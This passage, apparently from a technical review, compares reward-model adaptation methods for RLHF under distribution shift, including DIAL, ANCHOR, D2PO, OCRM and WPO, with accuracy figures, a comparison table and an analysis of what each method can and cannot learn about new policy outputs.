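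Most of the tests of DIAL involve other kinds of change. On Reddit comments from the SHP dataset, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labeled comments were in English and the new ones were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. The new comments were machine translations, and the paper doesn't mention anyone judging them again. The accuracy figures therefore show how often DIAL agreed with labels carried over from the English comments, and Korean readers might have preferred the other comment in a pair. In another test, a language model rewrote the labeled comments in formal English, and DIAL raised accuracy on the original, informal ones from 67.1% to 70.3%. The training data in that test had carried-over labels, but accuracy was measured against real votes on the comments people had seen.

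Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning, with a 2-billion-parameter policy and 227 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. After every pass through the prompts, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, the DIAL run also gave the reward model extra training and used a different learning-rate schedule, so adapting to the new answers may not be the only reason. Answers to these prompts either comply or refuse, so DIAL had a simple distinction to transfer. Essay quality was harder to transfer. A model trained on short fragments of student arguments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores for full essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, but training on real essay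 scores gave 0.86.

Le and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep the reward model from adapting too much. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes drift in its internal representations from those of the pretrained language model, on the theory that features learned in pretraining are useful for judging unfamiliar text. When a small model supplied labels for HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with real HelpSteer3 labels. With Qwen models, ANCHOR lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%. ANCHOR doesn't use the new outputs, so it can only help where pretraining has already supplied the right distinctions.

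### What each repair adds

In the opening example, a labeler preferred A to B, and the policy now writes C, which the labeler never saw. These methods handle that gap differently.

| Repair | What it learns about C | What takes the place of a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | Which of C and another output a labeler prefers | Nothing; the labeler judges C |
| D2PO | How a judge rates other recent outputs | The reward model's guess from those outputs |
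| RLP | Whether the policy's other answers agree with C | The rule that the most common answer is best |
| DIAL | What C's text is like | C's resemblance to old good or bad outputs |
| OCRM | Nothing directly | Old pairs, weighted by how likely the policy is to write them |
| WPO | Nothing directly | Old pairs, weighted without regard to who wrote them |

Only fresh labels and D2PO add labelers' judgments of recent outputs. RLP and DIAL add samples of what the policy now writes, without judgments of their quality. They must therefore rely on an assumption to infer quality, and when that assumption is wrong, more samples will only make the reward model more confident in the error.

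OCRM and WPO reweight the old labels but add no new ones. This can help when the old pairs include relevant comparisons that had little influence on the reward model because other comparisons were more common. For example, if some of the starting model's answers were already as long as the new policy's, giving them more weight could correct a reward for length. But no weighting could show that 400 words is too many if every old answer had 100 or 150.

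The moved penalty in OCRM fits neither group, because it adds no information and doesn't change the reward, but lets the policy optimize that reward further. Its gain of 7.9 points means that the original reward model was still useful beyond the range the original penalty allowed. How far from its training texts a reward remains useful depends on the task. In the artificial tasks of Singhal and colleagues, the distance was short. Policies trained with a total of 2,600 to 5,600 judgements, at least 1,000 of them on current outputs, generally earned more reward than policies trained with 50,000 judgements collected in advance.
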